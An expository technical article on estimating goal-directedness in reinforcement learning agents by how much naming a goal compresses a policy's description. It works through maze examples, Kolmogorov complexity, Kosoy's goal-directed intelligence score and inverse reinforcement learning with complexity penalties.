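# Practical estimators of compression-based goal-directedness in reinforcement learning agents

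## What it means to explain behaviour by a goal, in bits

Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system behaves as if it were trying to bring something about. A person running for a bus has a lot of it, a falling stone has none, and a thermostat is somewhere in between. AI safety researchers want to measure it because many of the harms they fear would come from a system that competently pursues an objective nobody meant it to have. One proposal measures it by how much naming a goal shortens the description of what the agent does. The exact measure depends on a quantity that no computer program can calculate, so researchers have to use cruder estimates for actual agents. Most of the estimators come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards.

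### The agent, its rewards and a small maze

Reinforcement learning represents an agent and its surroundings as a Markov decision process. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual definition, which has five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The reward function assigns a number to each transition (in simpler versions, to each state) and formally represents a goal. A policy is the agent's rule, possibly random, for choosing an action in each state.

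The discount factor, written γ, sets the weight of the future: a reward that arrives t steps from now counts for γ^t times its face value. The value of a policy π from a state s is the expected discounted total,

V^π(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

and an optimal policy is one that no other policy beats from any state. Several policies may tie.

As an example, an agent moves through a maze of 64 cells with no loops, so exactly one route joins any two cells. In each cell the agent can try to move up, down, left or right, and a move into a wall leaves it where it was. One cell is the goal, and the episode ends there. The reward is 1 for the move that enters the goal and 0 for every other move, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. An agent that starts k moves from the goal and takes the direct route gets a return of 0.9^(k−1), which is 1 from one move away and about 0.39 from ten. Every wasted move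 multiplies the return by 0.9 or less, so each of the 63 other cells has exactly one best move. With γ = 1, a policy that moved at random until it reached the goal would score as well as one that took the direct route.

### What a description costs

Suppose someone has watched this agent and wants to tell a second person what it does in every cell. The description length of the policy is the number of bits the message takes in a language they agreed on beforehand. Picking one of M equally treated options takes log₂ M bits, as Grünwald shows in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* by numbering the options in binary. One move out of four therefore takes 2 bits, and a table of moves for the 63 cells takes 126. (If the receiver doesn't know which cell to skip, the table needs a 64th entry, which adds 2 bits.) If both people have a map of the maze without the goal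 marked on it, and both know how to find the shortest route to a given cell, the sender can instead name the goal. The goal is one of 64 cells, so naming it takes 6 bits, 120 fewer than the 63-entry table.

The language must be fixed beforehand because, after seeing the policy, anyone can invent one in which the single digit 1 means "that policy". Grünwald therefore requires that the code exist before the data do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett makes the same point about names in a footnote to an essay on patterns. If every possible 900-dot picture gets its own name, the longest name needs 900 bits, as many as the picture itself. A short description is informative because so few policies have one. The maze has 2^126 tables of moves, and 6 bits can single out only 64 of them. If somebody filled in the table by tossing coins, the chance that some goal would generate it is at most 1 in 2^120.

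Kolmogorov complexity is an attempt to measure description length without depending on the choice of language. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x and then halts. Grünwald illustrates it with three strings of 10,000 bits. The first is 0001 repeated 2,500 times, which a one-line loop can print. The second records fair coin tosses, and almost certainly no program for it is much shorter than the string itself. The third has about four 0s for every 1 and lies in between, at roughly 0.72 bits per symbol, or about 7,200 bits in all. The invariance theorem, proved in the 1960s, shows that changing from one general-purpose programming language to another alters K(x) by at most a constant that does not depend on x.

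Grünwald identifies two problems that make Kolmogorov complexity, K, impractical to use directly. First, K is uncomputable, because no program can take an arbitrary string and return its shortest description. Second, the invariance theorem guarantees little for short strings, because its constant can be larger than the quantity being measured. The maze policy is only 126 bits long, while a program that translates one ordinary programming language into another can easily take thousands of bits. For a policy this short, the choice of language determines the answer, so anyone proposing an estimator has to justify that choice on other grounds.

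Real agents also make mistakes, which a message that names only the goal does not specify. Probabilities determine how many bits it takes to specify them. If no codeword begins another, so that messages can run together without commas, the codeword lengths L(x) must satisfy the Kraft inequality, Σ 2^(−L(x)) ≤ 1, and the terms of the sum behave like probabilities. Conversely, any probability distribution P yields a code that uses −log₂ P(x) bits for x, up to rounding. Likelier outcomes get shorter codewords, so a model compresses well exactly when it predicts well. The correspondence also turns a length into a prior, since a hypothesis that takes L bits to state gets weight 2^(−L). *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) uses this to interpret a measure of complexity as a prior.

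Suppose an agent in the maze makes the best move nine times in ten and otherwise picks evenly among the other three. Under a model with the correct goal and error rate, each best move takes −log₂ 0.9, or about 0.15 bits, to encode, and each mistake takes −log₂ (1/30), or about 4.9 bits. A hundred moves with ten mistakes take 63 bits, compared with 200 under a model that treats all four moves as equally likely. The sender also needs 6 bits to state the goal and a few more to state the error rate. Grünwald calls this a two-part code, and its total length is the length of the hypothesis plus the length of the data once the receiver has the hypothesis. If the model gives probability zero to a move the agent then makes, the second part becomes infinite, so an estimator for imperfect agents has to allow for error.

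The two-part code also connects the computable quantities to the ideal one. For any computable distribution P,

K(x) ≤ −log₂ P(x) + K(P) + a constant,

an inequality that *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes as the backbone of the whole approach. One way to print x is to write down the model and then the data as the model encodes them, and the shortest program can be no longer than that.

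### What the two sides already have

Nearly all of the 120-bit saving comes from the receiver already having a map and a planner (the procedure that turns a goal and a map into moves). If the cells form an eight-by-eight square, a wall may or may not stand at each of 112 places between neighbouring cells, so a plain description of the maze takes 112 bits. If the sender also has to send the map, the map and goal together take 118 bits, against 126 for the table of moves, and any program for finding routes, however short, will probably use up the remaining 8. The map can also be recovered from the table, because a loop-free maze of 64 cells has exactly 63 open passages and the 63 best moves cross each of them once.

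The receiver can be assumed to know the maze because the maze would be the same whatever the agent did, so its description belongs on neither side of the comparison. Leaving out the planner's description is harder to justify. But the planner has a fixed length, while the table grows with the maze, so a goal explanation saves more in larger mazes. In a maze of 1,024 cells, the table takes 2,046 bits and the goal takes 10. A planner that took 1,000 bits to write out would outweigh the saving in the small maze, but here it would still leave a saving of more than 1,000 bits.

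Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, use the policy network of AlphaGo, the go-playing program, as an example. The network maps a board position straight to a move without searching ahead, so it is as reactive as a thermostat. Yet a mechanical description of it would be a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, while the goal of winning at go is very short to state. They warn that "everything may look like an agent" if the goal-free explanation is penalised for computing time but the goal explanation is not penalised for planning. To prevent this, they double the penalty on the goal's length ℓ, changing the goal's weight from 2^(−ℓ) to 2^(−2ℓ). The factor of two is plainly an ad hoc fix that they do not derive.

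### Optimal for some reward

Every policy is optimal for some reward function, so optimality without a measure in bits can't tell us whether an agent has a goal. If the reward is zero everywhere, all policies earn the same total, so all of them are optimal. The same is true of any other constant reward in an environment that never ends. In the maze, episodes stop at the goal, so a constant reward of 1 per move favours staying away from the goal, and a constant of −1 favours hurrying to it, as an agent that wants to get there would. Ng and Russell met this problem when they founded inverse reinforcement learning, the inference of a reward function from observed behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* they call it degeneracy, meaning that a large set of rewards makes the observed policy optimal. Martin, in lecture slides on the subject, praises a reward function as a "brief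 and better description of behavior" but concedes that a constant one explains any policy.

The zero reward fails to explain the agent's behaviour because it makes all 2^126 tables equally good. It takes almost no bits to state, but the sender still needs 126 bits to specify which table the agent follows.

A reward function that fits only one policy causes more trouble than the zero reward, which fits every policy equally. Such a policy-copying reward can be written for any policy, even one that sends the agent back and forth between two cells forever. It gives 0 for each move the policy makes and −1 for any other move, so the policy earns the maximum return of 0 and is uniquely optimal. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives a version of this reward, repeating an earlier objection that a creature that merely twitches on the ground maximises a utility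 function that returns 1 if the creature does whatever it in fact does. A test that looks only at how sharply a reward predicts behaviour will give a policy-copying reward a perfect score. The definition of goal-directedness by the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy penalises such a reward for its length, so an estimator that drops the length penalty, or measures length badly, has to exclude these rewards in some other way.

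### The intentional stance

The idea that ascribing a goal is justified only if it helps predict behaviour comes from Dennett. *Intentional Systems* (1971) examines systems whose behaviour people can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs to them. Dennett called this strategy the intentional stance. It involves treating the system as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want, and predicting that it will act accordingly. Physics predicts a stone's fall better than a desire to reach the ground does, but a chess player's next move is practically impossible to predict from physics and fairly easy to narrow down by assuming the player wants to win. Dennett estimates that the stance usually eliminates about ninety percent of the legal moves, which by the arithmetic above is worth log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits a move. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) states the criterion in terms of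 compression. A pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than copying them out dot by dot, and the description may include a list of exceptions as long as the total is still shorter.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that this does not make goals objective, and that a measure of goal-directedness indicates only how well a formal model fits the system. Dennett, by contrast, held that the patterns exist whether or not anyone finds the short description. The maze example suggests that both views are partly right. Once the language, map and planner are fixed, comparing 126 bits with 6 is arithmetic and doesn't depend on the observer. But someone has to choose them, and a different choice can reduce the saving from 120 bits to none.

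### Four ways to estimate the saving

The estimators differ in which part of the description length they try to compute. Inverse reinforcement learning with a simplicity prior searches for a reward that predicts the agent's actions well and penalises each candidate for its length. Counting methods estimate how often a randomly drawn reward would produce the policy, and *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) divides that probability by the chance of drawing the same policy at random. Predictive comparisons measure how well a goal predicts the actions relative to a model without one. Orseau and colleagues use a mixture of reactive input-output rules as that model, while *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses an agent that chooses uniformly at random. Policy-compression methods start from the reward and estimate how short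 a program for the policy can be. For example, *Computing Complexity-aware Plans Using Kolmogorov Complexity* (2021) looks for the simplest optimal policy.

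## The uncomputable ideal and what can be bounded

### Kosoy's definition

Kosoy's definition turns the comparison between a goal and a policy into a single number, which she calls goal-directed intelligence. A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there is a utility function U and a prior ζ such that every policy π′ that does at least as well as π satisfies

K(π′) ≥ K(U) + D(ζ₀‖ζ) + g.

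The utility function scores a whole history of actions and observations, and in Kosoy's version it is a discounted sum of rewards. The prior is a probability distribution over the ways the environment might respond, and it stands for what the agent believes at the start. A policy does at least as well as π if its expected U under ζ is no lower. Rearranging gives the score itself:

g(π) = max over U and ζ of [ min over π′ of K(π′) − K(U) − D(ζ₀‖ζ) ],

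where π′ ranges over all the policies that do at least as well as π.

The minimum is the length of the shortest program that does at least as well as the agent, which may be much shorter than a program for π. Suppose an agent crosses an empty room by one of many equally short routes, which it picks using a long arbitrary list. Its policy takes many bits to write down, but a policy that always goes up before it goes left does just as well, so the list adds nothing to the score.

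K(U) is the penalty for the complexity of the goal. The last term penalizes strange beliefs, which can justify any behaviour as easily as strange goals can. For example, an agent that never leaves its corner is acting optimally if it believes that every other cell leads to disaster. Kosoy compares the agent's prior ζ with the Solomonoff prior ζ₀, which gives each computable environment a weight of about 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length of the shortest program for that environment. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average number of extra bits needed to encode observations drawn from ζ₀ with a code designed for ζ. If ζ puts 2^(−k) of its weight on ζ₀ and the rest on some other theory, the penalty is at most k bits. If ζ rules out something ζ₀ allows, the penalty is infinite. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy replaces this penalty with the description length of the machine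 whose random programs generate the prior.

The score takes the best U because nobody knows the agent's goal in advance. Kosoy contrasts her definition with Legg and Hutter's intelligence measure, which is roughly a policy's expected reward under the Solomonoff prior, with the reward included in the agent's observations. An agent that always heads straight for the wrong cell of a maze would do badly on a measure that rewards only the exit, but taking the maximum over U credits it with the goal that best accounts for its behavior. The maximum also keeps the score from falling much below zero, since the utility function that is zero everywhere has a very short description and every policy does equally well on it.

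Kosoy notes that if U and ζ are fixed, the score is essentially Eliezer Yudkowsky's older measure of optimisation power, which is higher when a smaller share of possible outcomes is at least as good as the one that occurred. Here the outcomes are policies, with more weight on short programs, so an estimator can try to measure the share by drawing policies at random.

*Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* contains a similar proposal. It defines "utility complexity" as the length of the shortest program for a utility function that makes the observed actions optimal, with outcome probabilities taken from Solomonoff's theory. The utility function therefore has to account for every mistake the agent makes, which lengthens it. Kosoy compares the agent only with policies that do at least as well, so a clumsy agent can still get a positive score if no short program does as well.

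### Rewards that copy the policy

A policy-copying reward is the obvious way to cheat, and an objector raised it with Kosoy directly. The program for such a reward is the policy's own program plus a short wrapper that checks the agent's actions against it, so every deterministic policy is optimal for a reward hardly longer than itself. The objector then pointed out that the wrapper also works in reverse. Anyone who has the reward can recover the policy by checking which action it pays for, so any trick that shortens the reward shortens the policy too. This gives

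K(π) ≤ K(U) + e,

where e is the small cost of the wrapper. The objector concluded that a policy could never be much more complex than its reward, which would leave every score near zero.

Kosoy replied that this is true of the copying reward, and that her definition rejects it for this reason. The copying reward is about as long as the policy, so it scores about zero. Other reward functions can be far shorter than the policy they explain, and the definition uses the best one.

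The reply follows from the objector's own inequality. The policy π earns the full copying reward, so the minimum in Kosoy's formula is at most K(π), and subtracting K(U) leaves at most e. In the 64-cell maze, a copying reward for an arbitrary table of moves takes about 126 bits to write and saves none. The objector wrongly applied the inequality to every U. A wrapper is enough to recover the table from "do what this table says", but deriving a table of moves from "reach this cell" requires planning.

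The reply requires measuring the lengths of the policy and the reward in the same language. Suppose an estimator measures the policy in bits but the reward by its number of separate parameters, and the copying reward has only one. The estimator would then assign a large gain to a creature that merely twitches.

Excluding copying rewards also doesn't show that the best remaining U is the agent's real goal. Armstrong and Mindermann used rewards of this kind to argue that behaviour alone can't determine a utility function. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy argues the opposite, at least for agents with very high scores. She conjectured that if one policy is the ideal policy for two computable utility functions, the functions are equivalent in a certain local sense. According to a later note in the same article, the conjecture is false as stated, though other versions might be true.

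### A short planner limits the score

If K measures only length, planning costs very little. Take the maze again, with a map that everyone has, so that there is no charge for beliefs. Let c be the length of a planner that finds an optimal policy π* for any utility function U. No policy beats π* on U, so π* is one of the policies that do at least as well as π, whatever π is. Given the map, a program for π* needs at most K(U) + c bits. The minimum in Kosoy's formula can't be larger than that, and subtracting K(U) leaves at most c. The same argument works for every U, so

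g(π) ≤ c for every policy π.

Because K doesn't count running time, the planner can try every possible table of moves and keep the best, which takes a few lines of code.

This cap is consistent with the 1,024-cell maze, where naming the goal saves more than 1,000 bits over the 2,046-bit table of moves, even after counting the 1,000-bit planner. Kosoy's score doesn't include that saving because it compares the goal with the shortest program for an equally good policy, not with the table. The planner applied to the goal produces the same policy as the table in 1,010 bits, so the shortest program is at most that long.

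Kosoy at first thought that this problem ruled out plain Kolmogorov complexity, because the phrase "optimal policy for U and ζ" describes the policy and is no longer than descriptions of U and ζ plus a constant. She later withdrew the claim. The Solomonoff prior is an uncomputable mixture of computable environments, so no program can compute the optimal policy for it, and the phrase doesn't correspond to any program. Every other prior with a finite penalty is also uncomputable. For any computable prior, there is a computable environment that always produces the observation to which the prior assigns the lowest probability. The Solomonoff prior gives that environment some weight, so the penalty for the computable prior is infinite.

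The proof that the score is capped fails without a planner. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent that maximises expected reward under the Solomonoff prior, gets an infinite score because no computable policy can match it. Computable policies can also score arbitrarily high. Only finitely many programs are shorter than any given length, so if no computable policy is optimal, some computable policy beats all of them.

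Kosoy's correction is sound, but it is little help in measuring actual agents. A maze or a simulator is a computable environment, so an optimal or arbitrarily near-optimal planner exists, and the cap applies again. Even under the Solomonoff prior, most of the problem remains. A critic of the 2023 version considered a program that approximates AIXI for a goal U with a precision setting n. Its length is roughly C + K(U) + K(n), where C is a constant. The Ackermann function grows so fast that a few bits are enough to specify an enormous n. The critic estimated that a policy that sets n to the Ackermann value at (k, k) would pursue U with extraordinary precision and still score no more than about 2C + log k. The critic presented this as a heuristic argument, not a proof. Kosoy agreed that it was important and said it was why she expected the unbounded definition to be only a toy model.

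Kosoy uses the usual remedy, which is to penalise computation time as well as program length, so that a very short program can't count as simple if it finds optimal behaviour only by running for an extremely long time. Her bounded version adds up five terms: the length of the program, the time and memory it takes to prepare the policy, and the time and memory it takes to run it. She takes logarithms of the times, so that a brute-force search over n bits adds about as much as writing the n bits down. A maze planner that tried all 2^126 tables would add about 126 bits for its time, the same as writing out the table, while one that worked outward from the goal through 64 cells would add about ten. A policy can now score highly because good actions take a lot of computation to find, even if checking whether they achieved the goal takes little. Kosoy leaves the weight on each resource open, and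 the choice of weights matters a great deal. At one bit per doubling of time, searching a chess tree of 10^120 games adds only about 400 bits.

### What an estimator can promise

Any actual code gives an upper bound on Kolmogorov complexity. By the same argument as for a probability model, if a code describes x in L(x) bits, then

K(x) ≤ L(x) + c_L,

where c_L is the length of the decoder. A better compressor lowers the bound. Someone could even run all programs in parallel and keep the shortest one that had printed x so far. The record would eventually reach K(x), but nobody could know when it had, because a shorter program might still be running.

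Lower bounds are much harder to get. Gregory Chaitin proved that for any consistent formal system of mathematics, there is a number such that the system can't prove any particular string's complexity exceeds it. A counting argument shows that fewer than one in 2^k strings of n bits have a program shorter than n − k bits, so a table filled in by coin tosses is almost certainly incompressible. These odds don't apply to a trained policy, because it isn't a random draw.

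A gain is the difference between two lengths, and subtracting one upper bound from another gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on that difference. Suppose the true lengths are 1,000 bits for the policy and 900 for its goal, so the true gain is 100 bits. An estimator that finds lengths of 1,400 and 950 bits gives a gain of 450, while one that finds 1,050 and 1,300 gives a loss of 250. All four lengths are valid upper bounds, but only the first estimate suggests that the goal explains anything.

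Kosoy's formula requires two searches as well as a subtraction, and the searches add sources of error because no practical method can try every utility function or every rival policy.

| What the estimator does | Effect on the estimated score |
|---|---|
| Tries only some of the utility functions | Too low |
| Tries only some of the policies that do as well | Too high |
| Uses more bits than necessary for the rival policies | Too high |
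| Uses more bits than necessary for the utility function | Too low |

The errors can cancel, but nothing guarantees that they will. A better reward-learning method raises the estimate and a better policy compressor lowers it, so the score can change between two versions of an estimator even if the agent stays the same. The same problem affects the agent and device mixtures of Orseau and colleagues, whose method MacDermott and colleagues describe as using a Solomonoff prior over utility functions. A program that computes the comparison needs a computable substitute for that prior, and each mixture then gives only an upper bound on the length of its side's shortest explanation of the behaviour.

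The score can still be bounded from above. Every policy does at least as well as itself, and the penalties for the goal and the prior can't be negative, so g(π) ≤ K(π) ≤ L(π) + c_L. A policy that always moves left has a program of a few bits, so its score can't be more than a few bits. Kosoy interprets the score as roughly the number of bits in the policy's description that contribute to its agency. For a policy that runs on a machine with a fixed number of internal states, the size of the machine's table limits the score, and she lists as an open problem whether any such policy comes close to that limit.

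An estimator can therefore certify only that a score is low. Certifying a high score would require proving that no short program does as well as the agent, and that kind of lower bound can't be obtained. A low score is not very reassuring, because a short program that searches hard for good actions, such as the critic's AIXI approximation, can be very capable.

The shortest description becomes computable if programs have a fixed limit on running time, because one can run every program up to a given length for the allowed time. This search is practical only for tiny programs. Kosoy also points to research that connects the difficulty of calculating time-bounded complexity with the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Most cryptography assumes that such functions exist, so there is probably no fast exact method for the time-bounded quantity either.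 An estimator can go further and consider only a small family of models, such as tables or small decision trees. It can then find the exact minimum, but only within that family.

### The constant that depends on the machine

Changing the programming language, or equivalently the universal machine, can change a score based on the difference between two description lengths by up to twice the constant in the invariance theorem. Under Kosoy's definition, a finite score changes by a bounded amount and an infinite score stays infinite. She counts this as an advantage over the Legg–Hutter measure, which has no comparable guarantee. She points out that for some machines even AIXI, which gets the highest possible Legg–Hutter score, behaves stupidly. It might repeat one action forever because its prior makes every other action look likely to lead to an inescapable hell.

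That guarantee is of little use in a known, computable environment. There, every score under plain K lies between about zero and the length of the shortest planner, which depends on the language. A language with a built-in instruction for finding shortest routes needs almost no planner for a maze, so every agent in the maze scores about zero. A language that can only shift single bits needs a much longer planner, which leaves room for a higher score. Changing the language can move a score across its entire range, so plain K gives no language-independent information about goal-directedness in this setting.

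An estimator can reliably measure how description lengths grow with the environment when the language and planner are held fixed. In the mazes, the difference in length between the table of moves and the name of the goal roughly quadruples each time the number of cells does, and no constant can account for that growth. This is still a comparison with a table, so it doesn't estimate Kosoy's score, but it does distinguish an agent that needs new instructions for every cell from one whose behaviour in ever larger mazes follows from a single short goal.

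Comparisons between agents are safer than absolute scores because, if an estimator uses the same code for two agents, the decoder adds the same number of bits to both bounds and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. However, the gap between each bound and the true complexity remains. If the code describes straight paths well and spirals poorly, an agent that walks in spirals will look less compressible than one that walks straight, even if both are equally simple.

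## Inverse reinforcement learning with a penalty on reward complexity

Kosoy's score uses the best utility function among all those a program can express, a space too large for any estimator to search. Inverse reinforcement learning narrows the search by fixing a family of candidate rewards and a planner that turns each reward into predicted actions. An analyst can then score each candidate by the number of bits needed to encode the observed actions given the reward, plus the number needed to encode the reward itself.

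### Choosing among the rewards that fit

The original method, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, starts from a complete policy and assumes that it is optimal. Suppose that rewards depend only on the state, and call the policy's action a₁. The reward for being in a state is then the same whatever the agent does there, so it drops out of the comparison between actions. What remains is the requirement that a₁ lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives this from the definition of an optimal policy, and in matrix form it reads

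(P₁ − P_a)(I − γP₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0 for every action a.

R lists the rewards of the states, P₁ and P_a hold the transition probabilities under a₁ and a, I is the identity matrix, and (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the value of the policy in each state.

These inequalities are linear in R, so a linear program can search for rewards that satisfy them. R = 0 always does, so to find a more informative reward, Ng and Russell maximize the gap between the chosen action and the alternatives, minus λ times the sum of the absolute rewards. The λ term favours sparse rewards, which are zero in most states. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) list this penalty and a cap on the size of each reward as the two additions needed when maximizing the gap. The program has to include the cap because multiplying every reward by ten also multiplies the gap by ten.

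So the founding method already had a penalty on complex rewards, though it measured the penalty in units of reward and left the analyst to pick λ. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave it a probabilistic reading. Their evidence is a list D of states and the actions an agent took in them, and the agent may make mistakes. They point out that such a list rarely singles out one reward. In their example an agent takes an action that leads to three different states with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and a high reward in any one of the three would explain why. They therefore compute a probability for every reward by Bayes' theorem:

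P(R | D) = P(D | R) P(R) / P(D).

The prior P(R) is the weight a reward R has before anyone observes the agent. The likelihood P(D | R) is the probability of the observed actions D if the agent pursues R. The posterior P(R | D) combines the two.

For the likelihood, they assume that the agent tries to maximise its total reward and that its policy doesn't change over time. The second assumption lets them multiply the probabilities of the individual actions. Each action's probability is proportional to exp(βQ*(s, a)), where Q*(s, a) is the discounted return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The rationality parameter β (they write α) sets how strongly the agent prefers better actions. When β is zero, the agent chooses at random, and when β is large, it almost always takes the best action.

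Computing a code length also requires the normalising constant that makes the action probabilities in each state add up to 1. This constant depends on R, but Ramachandran and Amir's formula for the posterior includes it in a single number that doesn't depend on R. Without the normalising constant, adding 10 to the reward of every state would make every action seem more likely, even though the predicted behaviour would be the same.

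Ramachandran and Amir suggest a different prior for each kind of problem. A uniform prior suits an analyst with no opinion about the rewards. If most states probably have negligible rewards, they recommend a Gaussian or Laplacian prior, both of which peak at zero. For planning problems with a few goal states, they use a distribution with peaks at the highest and lowest possible rewards. They tested their method in random environments of 10 to 1,000 states on two imperfect agents, a learner stopped before its training converged and an agent that looked only a limited number of steps ahead. With a uniform prior, their method recovered the true rewards much more accurately than Ng and Russell's, and the policies it produced lost less value.

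### The score in bits

Let L(R) be the length in bits of a reward in some fixed language. (How to choose the language is a problem of its own.) The penalised score is

S(R) = −log₂ P(D | R) + L(R).

If the prior gives each reward a weight proportional to 2^(−L(R)), then taking minus the logarithm of Bayes' theorem gives

−log₂ P(R | D) = S(R) + a term that doesn't depend on R.

The reward with the lowest score is therefore the most probable reward under a simplicity prior. Any other prior also corresponds to a penalty. A uniform prior penalises every reward equally, so it favours none of them. A Laplacian prior penalises rewards in proportion to their absolute size, as Ng and Russell's method does. Ramachandran and Amir state as a theorem that when the policy is optimal and fully known, the original method returns the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior. This also gives a way to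 interpret λ, which Ng and Russell left open. Dividing the logarithm of the posterior by β leaves a penalty of 1/(2σβ) per unit of reward, where σ is the width of the prior. Choosing λ therefore means making an assumption about how rational the agent is (β) and how large its rewards tend to be (σ).

When the reward and the actions are both measured in bits, there is no λ to choose, because each bit added to the reward has to save at least one bit on the actions. Suppose the agent in the 64-cell maze makes a mistake that takes 5.9 bits to encode. A longer reward could explain it by adding a bonus for that move in that cell, which takes 6 bits to name the cell and 2 to name the move. The bonus isn't worth adding if the mistake happens once, but it shortens the total description if the agent makes the same mistake twice.

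The same way of counting bits applies to agents whose goals change. Michini and How's *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* divides the observations into groups and looks for a simple reward for each group, where earlier methods looked for one complicated reward to explain everything. For an agent that goes to one cell and then to another over 40 moves, encoding the two goals takes 12 bits and encoding the time of the switch takes about 5 more, which is far fewer bits than it would take to encode half the moves as mistakes.

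### Softmax and epsilon-greedy

Ramachandran and Amir's likelihood is a softmax, a function that turns a list of values into probabilities. The main alternative is epsilon-greedy, in which the agent takes a best action except for a fixed fraction of the time, when it picks at random. Here the error rate ε is the probability of a move that isn't best, split evenly among the three others, whereas textbooks usually let the random pick include the best action. Ramachandran and Amir rule out an epsilon-greedy agent because it explores when it could be collecting reward.

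Epsilon-greedy assigns every mistake the same number of bits, however much value it loses, whereas softmax assigns more bits to mistakes that lose more value. Softmax seems right for a driver who takes a slightly slower road, but it has an odd effect in the maze. The reward there is 1 at the goal and the discount factor is 0.9, so k moves from the goal the best action is worth 0.9^(k−1) and bumping into a wall is worth 0.9^k. The difference is 0.1 one move from the goal, about 0.04 at ten moves and less than 0.005 at thirty. In a corridor, a β of about 94 makes the best move 95 percent likely ten moves from the goal, 99.98 percent likely one move away and only 37 percent likely thirty moves away. Compared with epsilon-greedy, softmax will therefore make an agent look less goal-directed if it makes mistakes 5 percent of the time everywhere, and more goal-directed if it makes more mistakes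 far from the goal.

A second complication with softmax is that its predictions depend only on the product of β and the reward, because doubling every reward doubles every Q*. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, in a closely related model, an expert whose rationality differs from the assumed value behaves exactly like one with the assumed value and a rescaled reward, as long as the rescaled reward stays within the allowed range. An estimator that encodes both β and the scale of the reward therefore encodes the same information twice. If the scale is fixed, as it is when the message only specifies a cell, β must encode all of that information.

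Epsilon-greedy is easier to use in a code because ε lies between 0 and 1. β has no natural upper limit, so averaging over it requires inventing a prior.

### Forty moves in the maze

Suppose the agent makes 40 moves in the maze, of which 38 are the best move toward one particular cell. A model that treats all four moves as equally likely needs 2 bits a move, or 80 bits. With an error rate of 0.05, each best move costs −log₂ 0.95, or 0.074 bits, and each mistake costs −log₂(0.05/3), or 5.9 bits. The total is

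38 × 0.074 + 2 × 5.907 = 14.6 bits.

Naming the goal takes 6 bits, which brings the whole message to 20.6 bits and the gain to about 59 bits. After about four moves, knowing the goal has saved more bits than it took to name it. Each further move that the true goal predicts and a rival goal does not divides the rival's probability relative to the true goal's by 57, because 0.95 divided by 0.05/3 is 57.

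The rate of 0.05 was convenient, since it is exactly the fraction of mistakes the agent made. An analyst who chose it before seeing the moves could fairly claim the 14.6 bits. An analyst who fitted it afterwards could not, because the receiver needs to know the rate before decoding anything. There are two honest alternatives. One is to fix a rate in advance and accept the loss if it turns out to be wrong. The other is to average the probability of the moves over all error rates from 0 to 1, each equally likely beforehand:

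∫ (1 − ε)³⁸ (ε/3)² dε = 1 / (41 × 780 × 9).

This comes to 18.1 bits. The three factors are the 41 possible counts of mistakes (0 to 40), the 780 ways of choosing which two moves were the mistakes, and the 9 ways for those two moves to go wrong. Averaging over the rate gives the same code length as sending the number of mistakes, where they occurred, and which wrong moves were made.

| Error rate | Bits for the 40 moves | Gain after 6 bits for the goal |
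|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0 | infinite | none |
| Fixed at 0.01 | 17.0 | 57.0 |
| Fixed at 0.05 | 14.6 | 59.4 |
| Fixed at 0.10 | 15.6 | 58.4 |
| Fixed at 0.25 | 22.9 | 51.1 |
| Averaged over 0 to 1 | 18.1 | 55.9 |

Any assumed error rate from 1 to 10 percent gives nearly the same answer, but assuming that the agent never errs ruins the estimate. Averaging over error rates takes 3.5 bits more than guessing the rate perfectly, and this extra length grows very slowly with the number of moves. With 4,000 moves in the same proportions, encoding the moves takes about 1,460 bits, and averaging adds only about 7.

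Because the fixed and averaged versions are valid codes, an agent that moves at random has at most one chance in 2^k of producing a gain of k bits or more. The fitted version has no such guarantee, because it leaves out part of the message. This hardly matters for a single agent with hundreds of moves, but it matters more when an analyst scores many agents on short records or fits several planner settings at once, since each setting adds a few bits of spurious gain. Gains also grow with the length of the record, so two agents are comparable only on the same number of moves or by their gain per move.

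### The best reward or all of them

The penalised score uses only the best reward. Bayesian model comparison uses the total evidence, which adds up the probability of the moves over every reward, weighted by the prior:

E = −log₂ Σ 2^(−L(R)) P(D | R).

The total evidence never takes more bits than the best score, because the best reward is one of the terms in the sum. It also never takes fewer bits than the moves do under the best-fitting reward, because a weighted average of probabilities can't exceed the largest of them. In the maze, every goal takes 6 bits to name, so the two estimators can differ by at most 6 bits.

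The best score and the total evidence diverge when several rewards predict the same moves. Suppose the agent always started on the same side of its goal, and seven more cells lie past the goal in the corridor. A move toward the goal is also a move toward each of those seven cells, so eight goals predict the 40 moves equally well. The best score still includes 6 bits for picking one of the 64 cells. The total evidence includes only 3 bits, because any of the eight goals works. At an error rate of 0.05, the message takes 20.6 bits under the best score and about 17.6 bits under the total evidence.

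Under the proposal that an agent has a goal to the extent that *naming the goal* shortens the description, the best score is the right measure. Kosoy's formula likewise takes a maximum over utility functions. The total evidence measures how well the moves fit the assumption that the agent pursues some goal, without identifying which. That is useful for sorting systems into agents and non-agents, and Orseau and colleagues compute it for the agent side of their comparison. But in the corridor, the total evidence gives the agent 3 extra bits because its goal is unclear.

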